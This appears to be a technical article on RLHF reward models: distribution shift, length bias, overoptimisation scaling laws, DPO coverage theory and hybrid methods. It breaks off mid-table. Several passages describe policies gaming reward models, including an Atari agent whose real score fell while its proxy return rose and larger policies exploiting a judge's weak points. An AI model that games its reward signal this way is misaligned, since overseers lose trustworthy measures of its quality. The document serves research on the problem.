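# Reward model distribution shift and length bias in preference-based training

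## How a reward model is trained and used

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of its outputs are better. Developers collect comparisons between pairs of outputs, fit a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those comparisons, and then train the language model to produce text that the reward model scores highly. The language model being trained is called the *policy*, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. Here the actions are responses to a prompt.

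A reward model only approximates the people whose choices it learned from, and it learned from a limited sample of text. As training changes the policy, its outputs become less like that sample and the reward model's scores become less reliable. Researchers call this difference between the responses a reward model learned from and those it scores *distribution shift*. The best-studied symptom is *length bias*, in which the score depends on response length more than the effect of length on quality justifies.

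*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and much later work follows the same steps. A pretrained language model first learns to imitate example responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The SFT model then generates responses (OpenAI also included summaries from other sources), labellers compare them in pairs, and the reward model learns from the comparisons. Finally, the policy, which starts as a copy of the SFT model, is trained to get higher scores from the reward model. Comparisons are easier to get than ideal answers written from scratch, but they still take a lot of work. OpenAI released 64,832 of them, and the labelling took thousands of hours.

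### From a comparison to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that office-holders change and the user should check a recent source. The annotator chose GPT-4's answer.

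The prompt, the two responses and the label together make one *preference pair*. The label does not record why one response was preferred. GPT-4's answer was more up to date, more cautious and longer, at thirty-three words against two. Any of these differences could explain the choice, and we can't tell from this pair alone which of them mattered.

The reward model is usually a language model too, often the SFT model itself, with an extra layer that outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y. To connect such numbers to choices, researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

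P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores predict an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

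loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Suppose that an untrained reward model gives the Zuma answer 0.2 and the Ramaphosa answer −0.3, and that the annotator chose the Ramaphosa answer. The chosen score minus the rejected score is −0.5, so the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 38% and the loss is 0.97. A training step raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's, and the size of the update is proportional to one minus the predicted probability, here 0.62. When the gap reaches 1, the loss is 0.31 and this factor falls to 0.27, so pairs that the model already correctly predicts with high confidence change it very little.

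Liu and colleagues point out that if the score is a weighted sum of features of the text, training the reward model is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. Features that have the same value in both responses cancel out. A feature that regularly differs between preferred and rejected responses gets a weight if it helps predict the labels, whether it is word count or accuracy.

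The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so comparisons cannot determine the scores themselves. Scores of 5 and 4 give the same prediction as −20 and −21. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that shifting all of a prompt's scores by the same amount, even if that amount differs between prompts, changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy under the training objective described below. A raw score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself and cannot be compared with a 3 on another prompt. Researchers choose a zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

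Disagreement among people also limits how well any model can predict these labels. The OpenAI researchers agreed with one another on about 73% of the summary comparisons they checked. Doubling the training data raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons by only about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. The 6.7-billion-parameter version, trained on all the data, began to approach the accuracy of a single human.

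### Training the policy against the score

From here on the reward model takes the annotator's place. The policy generates its own answers to the South African question, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Left at that, the policy could wander anywhere the score happened to be high, so the standard objective includes a penalty for departing from a *reference policy*, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model:

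maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here, it is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of how much more probable each response is under the policy than under the reference. It is measured in nats and is zero when the distributions are identical. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it makes the policy less likely to collapse onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

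This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take from earlier work:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference policy, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. For a given prompt, the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and the distribution above. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the objective is highest when the policy equals that distribution.

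The coefficient β sets how much reward it takes to justify a departure from the reference policy. If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 1, the optimal policy gives the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often at β = 1, 7.4 times as often at β = 0.5, and about 22,000 times as often at β = 0.1. A very large β keeps the policy close to the reference, and a β near zero puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring response. Errors in the score have the same exponential effect. If the reward model overrates one answer by a single point, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 will produce it about 22,000 times too often relative to a correctly scored answer.

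Computing this solution directly is infeasible for a language model because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Several methods approximate the solution or avoid the need to compute it.

Early RLHF systems used a reinforcement-learning algorithm called *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO). The policy generates responses, and PPO raises the probability of those whose score, after the KL penalty, is higher than a separate network, the value function, predicted. PPO also clips the ratio between new and old probabilities, which removes the incentive to move the policy far in any one update.

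*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which drops the value network and instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four responses with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 therefore get advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves the advantages unchanged.

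In *best-of-N*, the model generates N responses and the user keeps the one with the highest score, without training the policy. The usual formula for the resulting KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 nats for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges the exact solution to express the reward in terms of the optimal policy, as r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The Z(x) term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels from the Bradley–Terry formula. DPO can therefore train the policy directly on preference pairs, with the remaining term serving as an implicit reward. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

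These methods differ in where their responses come from. *On-policy data* are preference pairs whose responses came from the current policy. Off-policy pairs come from other models or from earlier versions of the policy. Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, which become more off-policy as training goes on. PPO and GRPO draw fresh responses from the current policy, but the reward model that scores them was trained on older ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) attributes the growing inaccuracy of the scores to this mismatch.

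*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) shows how much fresh responses can matter. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary user requests and tested it on AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which GPT-4 judges the answers, with a correction for length. The starting model won 27.3% of comparisons. DPO reached 53.2% with responses generated before training began and 83.1% with responses generated anew at every step. It still reached 81.6% when the generating model was refreshed only every ten steps. GRPO scored 75.2%. One fixed reward model ranked the responses throughout, so the gain came from fresher responses and not from new human judgements.

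### Overoptimisation and the gold reward model

*Overoptimisation* is training past the point where a rising reward-model score still means better responses. Stiennon and colleagues observed it when they trained several summarisation policies against an early version of their reward model, each with a weaker KL penalty than the last, and had labellers compare each policy's summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, human preference for them fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's score was anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences.

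Every point on such a curve requires a new batch of human labels, and detecting small differences between policies takes a large batch. To avoid this expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a *gold reward model*, a 6-billion-parameter model whose score they treated as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against a proxy and recorded the gold score as they went. The proxy approximates the gold model roughly as an ordinary reward model approximates human judgement, but the gold score of any response can be computed without more human labels.

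Gao and colleagues measured whole curves instead of a few points, and found that the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-N, it followed d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b). They chose this form using data up to N = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it at N = 60,000, where the KL divergence is about 10 nats.

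In their PPO runs, the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, not on the size of the KL penalty. The penalty did no more than stopping training early would have. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings, so the penalty may still help elsewhere.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, applied the method at a larger scale, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score they could reach grew very slowly with the number of comparisons, roughly as the square root of its logarithm, though for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fits almost equally well. A gold model also lets researchers control the noise in the labels. When the team drew labels at random from Bradley–Terry probabilities, a third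 of them flipped, but the trend remained, with a somewhat looser fit. The team used best-of-N or reweighted a pool of 8,192 responses per prompt according to the exact solution above, and trained no policies, so their figures describe an idealised optimiser.

A gold model cannot measure the gap between labels and what people actually want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation, because labellers may choose an answer that only appears to be what they asked for, and the setup does not reproduce that error. They also note that reward models correlate with one another, so the results might not carry over to human labels. The problem is acute for length bias because, if the gold model itself overrates long answers, a proxy that learns the same bias will look accurate and longer responses will be scored as better.

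## Why a reward model fails on responses it has not seen

Distribution shift alone does not necessarily make a reward model inaccurate. Machine-learning models often predict well on new inputs, and a reward model that had learned exactly what people value would score any response correctly. Ackermann and colleagues explain why a reward model that has learned something slightly different becomes less accurate as the policy changes, and why more data of the original kind does not fix the problem.

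### The misspecification argument

In the best case, labellers compare an unlimited number of response pairs from the SFT model. Training then finds the parameters with the lowest average loss on those pairs, which Ackermann and colleagues write as θ°. They assume that no setting of the parameters reproduces human judgement exactly, which statisticians call *misspecification*. Under this assumption, a reward model with parameters θ° must be wrong about some responses. Because the loss is averaged over what the SFT model writes, errors on responses it rarely writes add very little to the average loss.

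Training then changes the policy, and with it the mix of responses that need scores. Some other setting of the parameters, θ*, would fit human judgement best on the new mix. The two settings generally differ, because the cheapest compromise depends on which responses are common. By the definition of a best fit:

loss of θ° on the current policy's responses ≥ loss of θ* on the current policy's responses

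The two sides are equal while the policy is still the SFT model, typically only for the first update. After that, PPO or GRPO computes each update from scores that are not the best available for the current responses, so the updates point in a somewhat wrong direction. The policy that maximises θ°'s score generally scores lower under θ* than the policy that maximises θ*'s score. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that standard RLHF may never reach the best policy, even with unlimited preference pairs and unlimited training.

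More pairs from the SFT model make the estimate of θ° more precise but do not move θ° closer to θ*. Ackermann and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the extra loss. The bound is the sum of two differences, each between a model's loss on the new responses and its loss on the old ones, and it does not go to zero as the data grow. The paper states that both differences are positive whenever the two policies differ, but its definitions guarantee only that the sum is not negative. One difference can be negative if, for instance, the preferred response is easier to predict in the new policy's pairs. The main argument does not depend on this step.

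As the policy changes, the frequency of each pair changes, but labellers would still judge any given pair the same way. Training on fresh labels for the current policy's responses would therefore lead to θ*. In theory, so would importance weighting, which weights the old pairs by how often the current policy would produce them relative to the old one.

### An illustration with one feature

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a single feature x, perhaps the amount of detail, determines how good a response is, and the true reward is 2x − x². The reward rises to a maximum of 1 at x = 1 and then falls. Across the SFT model's responses, x is normally distributed with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.2, so only about one response in 4,000 has x above 1.

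The reward model is a straight line, fitted to the true rewards rather than to comparisons to keep the arithmetic short. For normally distributed data with mean m, the least-squares slope is 2 − 2m, which is 1.4 here, and the full line is 0.05 + 1.4x. This line fits the SFT model's responses very well, accounting for 96% of the variance in true reward.

Here, the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective multiplies a normal distribution by the exponential of a straight line, which gives another normal distribution with the same spread and a higher mean. The mean rises by the variance times the slope divided by β, or 0.04 × 1.4/β.

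| β | Mean of x | KL from the SFT model (nats) | Average score on the line | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no optimisation | 0.30 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 3.9 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| 0.08 | 1.00 | 6.1 | 1.45 | 0.96 |
| 0.02 | 3.10 | 98 | 4.39 | −3.45 |

Light optimisation works well because the line, despite having the wrong shape, slopes the right way across the SFT model's responses. At β = 0.1, the true reward doubles. At β = 0.02, the policy is far past the peak of the true reward, where more of the feature makes responses worse. The line's score is still rising there, so the score alone can't be used to detect where the true reward began to fall.

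In this example, θ* is the best line for responses centred on 3.1, and its slope is −4.2. The line with slope 1.4 is θ°, and a million more responses from the SFT model would leave its slope at 1.4.

The last row is extreme, since even the largest best-of-N test by Gao and colleagues reached only about 10 nats. In this example, a policy 10 nats from the SFT model would have a mean of 1.19 and a true reward of 0.92, which is only slightly past the true reward's peak.

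### What changes with a richer model

If the reward model could be any quadratic curve, the best fit on the SFT model's responses would be the true reward, 2x − x², which is also the best fit on every other set of responses. Then θ° and θ* coincide, and the argument above no longer applies. More data of the original kind then helps, because the fitted curve converges on the true one everywhere. Optimising this reward model at β = 0.02 would move the mean to 0.86 and the true reward to 0.97.

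A rich enough model turns a permanent error into one that more data can reduce, but the error can still shrink slowly where data are thin. If the quadratic model learns from 1,000 SFT responses, and each reward measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 1, the fitted curve is typically off by about 0.04 at x = 0.3 and about 4.4 at x = 3.1. Both errors are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses, so reducing the second to 0.04 would take more than ten million responses.

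Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argue in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that a model with enough capacity and unlimited data from the right distribution will recover the correct reward function. They add that, in the extreme case, a lookup table would be enough. A lookup table can represent any reward function, but it holds no information about a response that nobody has labelled.

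Aouad and colleagues analyse a model close to that extreme. Each response has its own independent, normally distributed reward, so comparisons reveal nothing about responses outside them. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they prove that no policy can beat the average response by more than

s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where s is the standard deviation of the rewards and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly log(pM), moving further from the reference policy brings no more reward. They recommend setting the KL budget in proportion to that logarithm, so collecting ten times as many comparisons justifies only about 2.3 more nats.

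Their proof also helps explain why true reward falls in practice. If the proxy score of each response is its expected true reward given the comparisons, then any policy's expected proxy score equals its expected true reward. Gains level off when the data run out, but the proxy does not keep rising while the true reward drops. Scarce data used this way therefore cannot explain overoptimisation on its own. The proxy must also be overconfident about responses far from its data, as the straight line was at x = 3.1.

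A real reward model is somewhere between the straight line and the lookup table. Ackermann and colleagues assume the reward model is misspecified, but do not measure how far a network with billions of parameters falls short of human judgement.

### Low error on the training data, large losses after optimisation

Developers usually check a reward model on held-out pairs from the same source as its training data. A good result there puts no useful limit on *regret*, the gap in true reward between the best available policy and the one that training produces. This follows from the exact solution, and the one-feature example shows it. The line accounts for 96% of the variance, yet at β = 0.02 its policy scores 4.4 lower on the true reward than a policy trained on that reward would. Ackermann and colleagues name Fluri and colleagues (2025) among the earlier researchers who discussed overoptimisation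 as a consequence of distribution shift.

Regret can be high even when the reward model scores almost every response correctly. Suppose the SFT model writes one type of response once in a million samples, and the reward model gives it a 2 when its true reward is −1. Every other response has a true reward and a score of 0. The average error on the SFT model's responses is then three millionths of a point. A dataset of 65,000 pairs contains 130,000 responses, so the chance that it includes even one response of this type is about 12%.

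At β = 0.1, optimisation multiplies the odds of this type by e^20, or about 485 million, so it makes up 99.8% of what the policy writes. The policy has moved nearly 14 nats from the SFT model, but the penalty is only 1.4 points, less than the 2 points the reward model gives. At β = 0.2 the type makes up about 2% of the output, so a stronger penalty does protect against an error of this size. The type's true reward does not affect these results. Even if it were −1,000, the average error on the SFT model's responses would be only about a thousandth of a point.

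### Early evidence from Atari and from gold reward models

Leike and colleagues reproduce a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues on Atari games, where the game's score supplies the true reward. The experimenters froze the fully trained reward model from their best run and trained a new agent against it from scratch. During training, the agent's return according to the frozen model rose while its actual game score fell sharply.

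Leike and colleagues classify the result as the agent gaming the reward model, and suggest that inputs which happen to fool a neural network may be one source of such failures. A plot of the two returns cannot show whether the cause was such inputs or ordinary extrapolation error. Leike and colleagues also report that similar failures occurred in earlier experiments whenever the reward model did not keep learning alongside the agent. If people keep giving feedback on the agent's current behaviour, they can correct loopholes as the agent finds them.

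Gao and colleagues studied the same question in language models. Under PPO, the gold score followed d(a − b·log d), where d is again the square root of the KL divergence. This function peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). With a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and 90,000 training comparisons, they could keep the coefficient a fixed across proxy sizes, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. With larger proxies, the gold score therefore peaked at a larger d and reached a higher value.

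Gao and colleagues also argue that simple noise cannot explain why the gold score eventually falls. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed. Selecting for a higher proxy score then still raises the expected gold score. If the two variances are equal, for example, a response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is, on average, 1 point above average on the gold model. The expected gold score can fall only if the noise has a different distribution or the relationship between the two scores breaks down. Gao and colleagues expected the breakdown to be the main cause, as the policy's responses drift out of the proxy's training distribution, and they interpreted the decline in b as growing robustness to that drift. They did not measure the proxy's accuracy during optimization to confirm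 this.

The drift occurs even without training the policy, as in best-of-N sampling. Responses that each scored highest out of 1,000 are, as a group, quite different from the ordinary samples that the proxy learned from.

In these experiments, reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. Using four times as many comparisons gave a substantial improvement, but making four passes over the same comparisons was no better than making one. These results are compatible with the misspecification argument, which concerns the error that would remain even with unlimited data. Every proxy was smaller than the gold model and learned from a limited dataset, so capacity and data probably both contributed to the error, and the curves do not separate their effects.

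Dropping the separate reward model does not remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the overoptimization formula for PPO also describes DPO and related methods when GPT-4 win rates replace the gold score. The formula fitted those win rates with about half the error of a quadratic curve. DPO's implicit reward is also learned from a fixed set of pairs, so it can fail in the same way when the policy produces responses unlike those in the pairs.

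### Generative reward models in the training loop

A *generative reward model* is a language model that reads a prompt and two responses and writes which one is better. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested whether the reward models that are most accurate on a fixed set of response pairs also train the best policies. The tests used creative writing, where no program can check whether an answer is correct.

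Their gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the higher-voted story in each pair as the preferred one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used it to label more pairs of human-written stories, and trained smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those labels. They trained "Answer-Only" judges with supervised fine-tuning to give a verdict immediately, and "Thinking" judges with GRPO to write out their reasoning first.

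The team then trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with online DPO. At each step, the current policy wrote two stories per prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the trainer discarded pairs whose two verdicts cancelled out. The team saved sample stories every ten steps. The gold evaluator later compared these stories to give each stage of training an Elo rating, which is also used to rank chess players by their results against one another.

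On the fixed pairs, Thinking judges were more accurate at every size. GRPO raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold labels from 60.0% to 83.2%. In the training loop, however, Answer-Only judges produced the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. Their average lead across all eight was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 67% of comparisons. The 95% interval for the gap was above zero in five settings. Those intervals reflect only the stored comparisons, and the team did not repeat the training runs.

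The ratings also fell after their peaks, by an average of 60 points with Answer-Only judges and 130 with Thinking judges. In one comparison, a policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge reached 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. The same policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of that judge, which was much less accurate on the fixed pairs, was rated 542 at that step.

A separate test evaluated one Thinking judge at different points in its training. Its agreement with the gold labels on a fixed set of pairs rose from 79.2% after 250 steps to 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step checkpoint trained the better policy.

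In the newer study, larger policies peaked earlier in training. With a 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, while the two smallest policies were still near their best at the end of the run. Larger policies may find a judge's weak points sooner. Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, but the two findings do not necessarily conflict, since the newer study's peaks are given in training steps rather than KL divergence.

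Lowering DPO's β from 0.1 to 0.002 under an Answer-Only judge raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122, so weaker regularisation did not cause a collapse. The smoothed KL estimates at those peaks were 0.06 and 0.89 nats, so the policies had probably not moved far enough from the reference policy for the gold rating to start falling. The straight line in the one-feature example also predicted well over a short distance.

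Distribution shift is a plausible explanation for the reversal between the two kinds of judge, but the study does not establish it. The judges differed in training method as well as in whether they wrote out their reasoning. The gold evaluator is also an Answer-Only model from the same family, so it may share the Answer-Only judges' biases. It was trained on human-written stories but rated machine-written ones, so it faced distribution shift too. When Raychev and colleagues had a different and much larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories from the peaks, it preferred the Answer-Only policy's story in 42 of them, close to an even split. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the Answer-Only policy's peak began with the same line, but the gold evaluator still rated them highly. No human readers took part in the study.

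### Whether pairwise models avoid the problem

Making a reward model larger cannot remove every kind of misspecification. A standard reward model gives each response one number, and some patterns of preference do not fit any set of numbers. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three people and three responses, A, B and C. The first person ranks them C, A, B, the second B, C, A, and the third A, B, C. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

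Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores reproduce each response's average win rate against the training data. Suppose two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the three responses are equally common, each wins half the time on average and all three get the same score. If B makes up half of the data and the other two a quarter each, A is compared with B more often, so its average win rate rises to 54%, while C's falls to 46%. The fit then puts A about a third of a point above C and predicts that 58% of people prefer A to C, when only a third do. If C is the common response instead, B gets the highest score, even though people's preferences are the same. The general theorem is that whenever preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the best reward model depends on the distribution that supplied the responses.

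Munos and colleagues propose learning a *preference model*, which takes two responses as input and predicts the probability that a person prefers the first. The ideal prediction for a pair is the share of people who prefer the first response, which does not depend on how often the pair appears in the data. They therefore claim that a preference model is essentially insensitive to the data distribution.

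The paper limits its claim to pairs that the data distribution can produce, and it assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent the right probability for every pair. With an approximate model or finite data, the paper acknowledges that predictions may still depend on the distribution, and it presents reduced dependence as a general expectation. Its own method adds a KL penalty, partly because a preference model may be more accurate near the policy that supplied its data.

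Their comparison also sets an ideal preference model against a reward model that cannot fit the preferences. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds exactly and the reward model is flexible enough, the reward model's predictions do not depend on the data distribution either. The argument of Ackermann and colleagues also applies to a preference model of limited capacity. In the one-feature example, a pairwise model that uses only the difference in x would learn from the SFT model's responses that more of the feature is better, and at x = 3.1 it would be as wrong as the line.

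The paper's experiments compare finished summarisation policies, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge, and do not test sensitivity to the data distribution. One policy trained with the new method beat the RLHF baseline in about 60% of comparisons, but Munos and colleagues say the result does not establish which approach is better, because the quality of the two learned models could also explain it.

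Raychev and colleagues used pairwise judges, and policies trained against them still declined after their peaks, so reading both responses together does not prevent overoptimisation. It may still reduce overoptimisation, but they did not test this because they included no reward model that scores one response at a time. A direct test would be to train both kinds of model on the same SFT pairs and track their accuracy on pairs from successive stages of the policy's training.

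## How much of the response space the preference data must cover

The harm that a reward model's errors on rare responses can do depends on how much more often the new policy writes those responses. Reinforcement learning theory measures this with a *coverage coefficient*:

coverage coefficient of π = maximum over x and y of π(y | x) / μ(y | x)

Here π is the policy of interest, often the best one available, and μ is the distribution from which the responses in the preference pairs were sampled. If both assign zero probability to a response, the ratio is defined as zero.

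Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 in the data. The target policy gives them probabilities of 0.06, 0.04 and 0.90. The ratio is about 0.1 for A and B and 90 for C, so the coverage coefficient is 90. Only about 20 of 1,000 preference pairs contain C, which the target policy produces 90% of the time.

The coefficient limits how much an average error can grow. If the reward model's mean squared error on the data is 0.01, its mean squared error on the target policy's responses is at most 90 times that, or 0.9. The error reaches this limit if the reward model is exactly right about A and B and wrong by one point about C.

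### Global and local coverage

*Global coverage* means that a single constant bounds the coefficient for every policy. Since a policy could write the same response every time, the data distribution must give every response a probability of at least one divided by that constant. In the example the constant is 100. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens. At least one of them has a probability of 10^−470 or less, so the constant is at least 10^470.

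*Local coverage* requires a bound on the ratio only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses the distinction to compare DPO with RLHF, assuming that the reference policy generated the responses in the data. The local constant is never larger than the global one, but a small KL divergence does not guarantee a small ratio, because the KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio. Suppose the reference policy generates some response once in 220,000 samples, and a new policy generates it 10% of the time while keeping the other responses in their old proportions. The ratio for that response is 22,000, but the new policy's KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.9 nats.

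The best policy under the KL-penalised objective has a firmer limit on how much it can raise a response's probability. It multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and divides by Z, the average of that multiplier over the reference policy's responses. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the multiplier is at most e^(1/β) and Z is at least 1. At β = 0.1, no response can become more than e^10, or about 22,000, times as probable as under the reference policy, however many responses are possible. The best policy comes close to this limit when a rare response has a reward of 1 and all others have a reward of 0. A one-in-a-million response then rises to 2.2% of the output, about 21,600 times its reference probability.

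### What DPO leaves undetermined

DPO learns from differences between the two responses in each pair. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) prove in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that, even with unlimited labels, a perfect fit fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of two responses that appear in the data. A response that never appears in the data can get any probability.

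Suppose the best policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60, and the preference pairs contain only A and B. The labels then determine only that A should be three times as probable as B. A policy with probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0 also satisfies this, as does one with 0.03, 0.01 and 0.96, so DPO's loss is identical for all three policies. Xiong and colleagues conclude that DPO is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the data distribution gives some probability to every response the best policy can produce.

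Song and colleagues give a counterexample showing that even this is not enough if the learned policy can write responses that the best policy never would. For example, suppose the reference policy writes A and B half the time each and never writes C. Let the true rewards of A and B both be 0 and β be 0.1, so the reference policy is already the best one. Now suppose DPO's implicit rewards for A and B are both too low by 0.01. The learned policy then gives each of them a probability of 0.5 · e^(−0.1), or about 0.452, and the remaining 9.5% goes to C. The implicit reward is very accurate on the data, but the KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite, so the KL-penalised objective is minus infinity. Xiong and colleagues exclude this case by considering only policies that write the same set of responses as the best policy.

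The counterexample shows that such a policy can fit the data accurately, but not that DPO training would find it. The penalty is also infinite only because the reference policy gives C a probability of exactly zero. If the reference policy wrote C once in a trillion samples, the same learned policy would be 2.3 nats away and the penalty would be about 0.23 points. The learned policy would still write C almost one time in ten, and no comparison in the data would show whether C was any good.

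Song and colleagues also prove that global coverage is sufficient for DPO. With global coverage, DPO's shortfall on the KL-penalised objective is at most proportional to the global coverage constant times √ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the implicit reward on the data.

### Why online RLHF needs less coverage

In this comparison, "online" RLHF means a method such as PPO with a fixed reward model. Nobody labels the policy's new responses, so DPO and online RLHF learn from the same human judgements.

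Online RLHF has an advantage because its reward model's scores are bounded, which developers commonly enforce by clipping or normalising them. DPO's implicit reward depends on the logarithm of a probability ratio and has no such bound. In the one-in-a-trillion case above, the implicit reward for C is about 2.5, although the data do not support it. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the exact RLHF solution could raise C's probability to at most about two in a hundred million.

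Online RLHF measures its KL penalty on responses from the current policy. If the policy begins to produce responses that were rare under the reference policy, those responses raise the penalty. DPO enforces its penalty only through the pairs in its dataset, which may not contain any such responses.

Bounded scores limit how far the policy can move from the reference policy. For the exact solution, the KL divergence equals the policy's average score divided by β, minus log Z. By Jensen's inequality, log Z is at least the reference policy's average score divided by β. The KL divergence is therefore at most the gap between the two average scores, divided by β, so it cannot exceed 10 nats when scores lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1. Song and colleagues prove that local coverage out to that distance is enough to keep the shortfall of online RLHF at most proportional to the local coverage constant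 times √ε.

The difference between RLHF and DPO depends on the reward model's scores being bounded. Song and colleagues acknowledge that if a reward model could give C an unlimited score, RLHF would fail in the same way as DPO. They also leave open whether online RLHF needs local coverage or could succeed with less.

A still weaker requirement is that the data cover only the best policy. Song and colleagues conjecture that this is too little for RLHF with a KL penalty, because the penalty can stay small even when some ratios are very large. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proves that it can be enough with a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the average ratio instead of the average log ratio. In the first example, the average ratio over the target policy's responses is 81, while the KL divergence is only 3.8 nats. Their method, χPO, changes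 one line of DPO to add the chi-squared penalty, which penalizes the policy more for favoring responses that are rare in the data.

The number of comparisons that χPO needs depends on how well the data cover the policy it is trying to match, and poor coverage of other policies does not increase it. Huang and colleagues therefore argue that overoptimisation on a fixed dataset comes at least partly from using the data poorly, not just from a lack of information. The χPO guarantee assumes Bradley–Terry preferences. For general preferences, which may be cyclic, they prove that covering a single policy is not enough for any method.

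### HyPO combines a fixed dataset with fresh samples

Song and colleagues designed *hybrid preference optimisation* (HyPO) to fix the weakness in DPO with less computation than online RLHF needs. HyPO uses DPO's loss as its main loss, computed on a fixed set of preference pairs, and adds online RLHF's KL penalty on fresh responses. At each step, the current policy generates responses to some of the prompts, and the penalty lowers the probability of those that have become much more probable than they were under the reference policy. These responses need no labels or scores, so HyPO needs no reward model or value network.

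The team compared HyPO and DPO on Reddit summarisation, with GPT-4 as the judge. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Policy size | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference policy (nats) |
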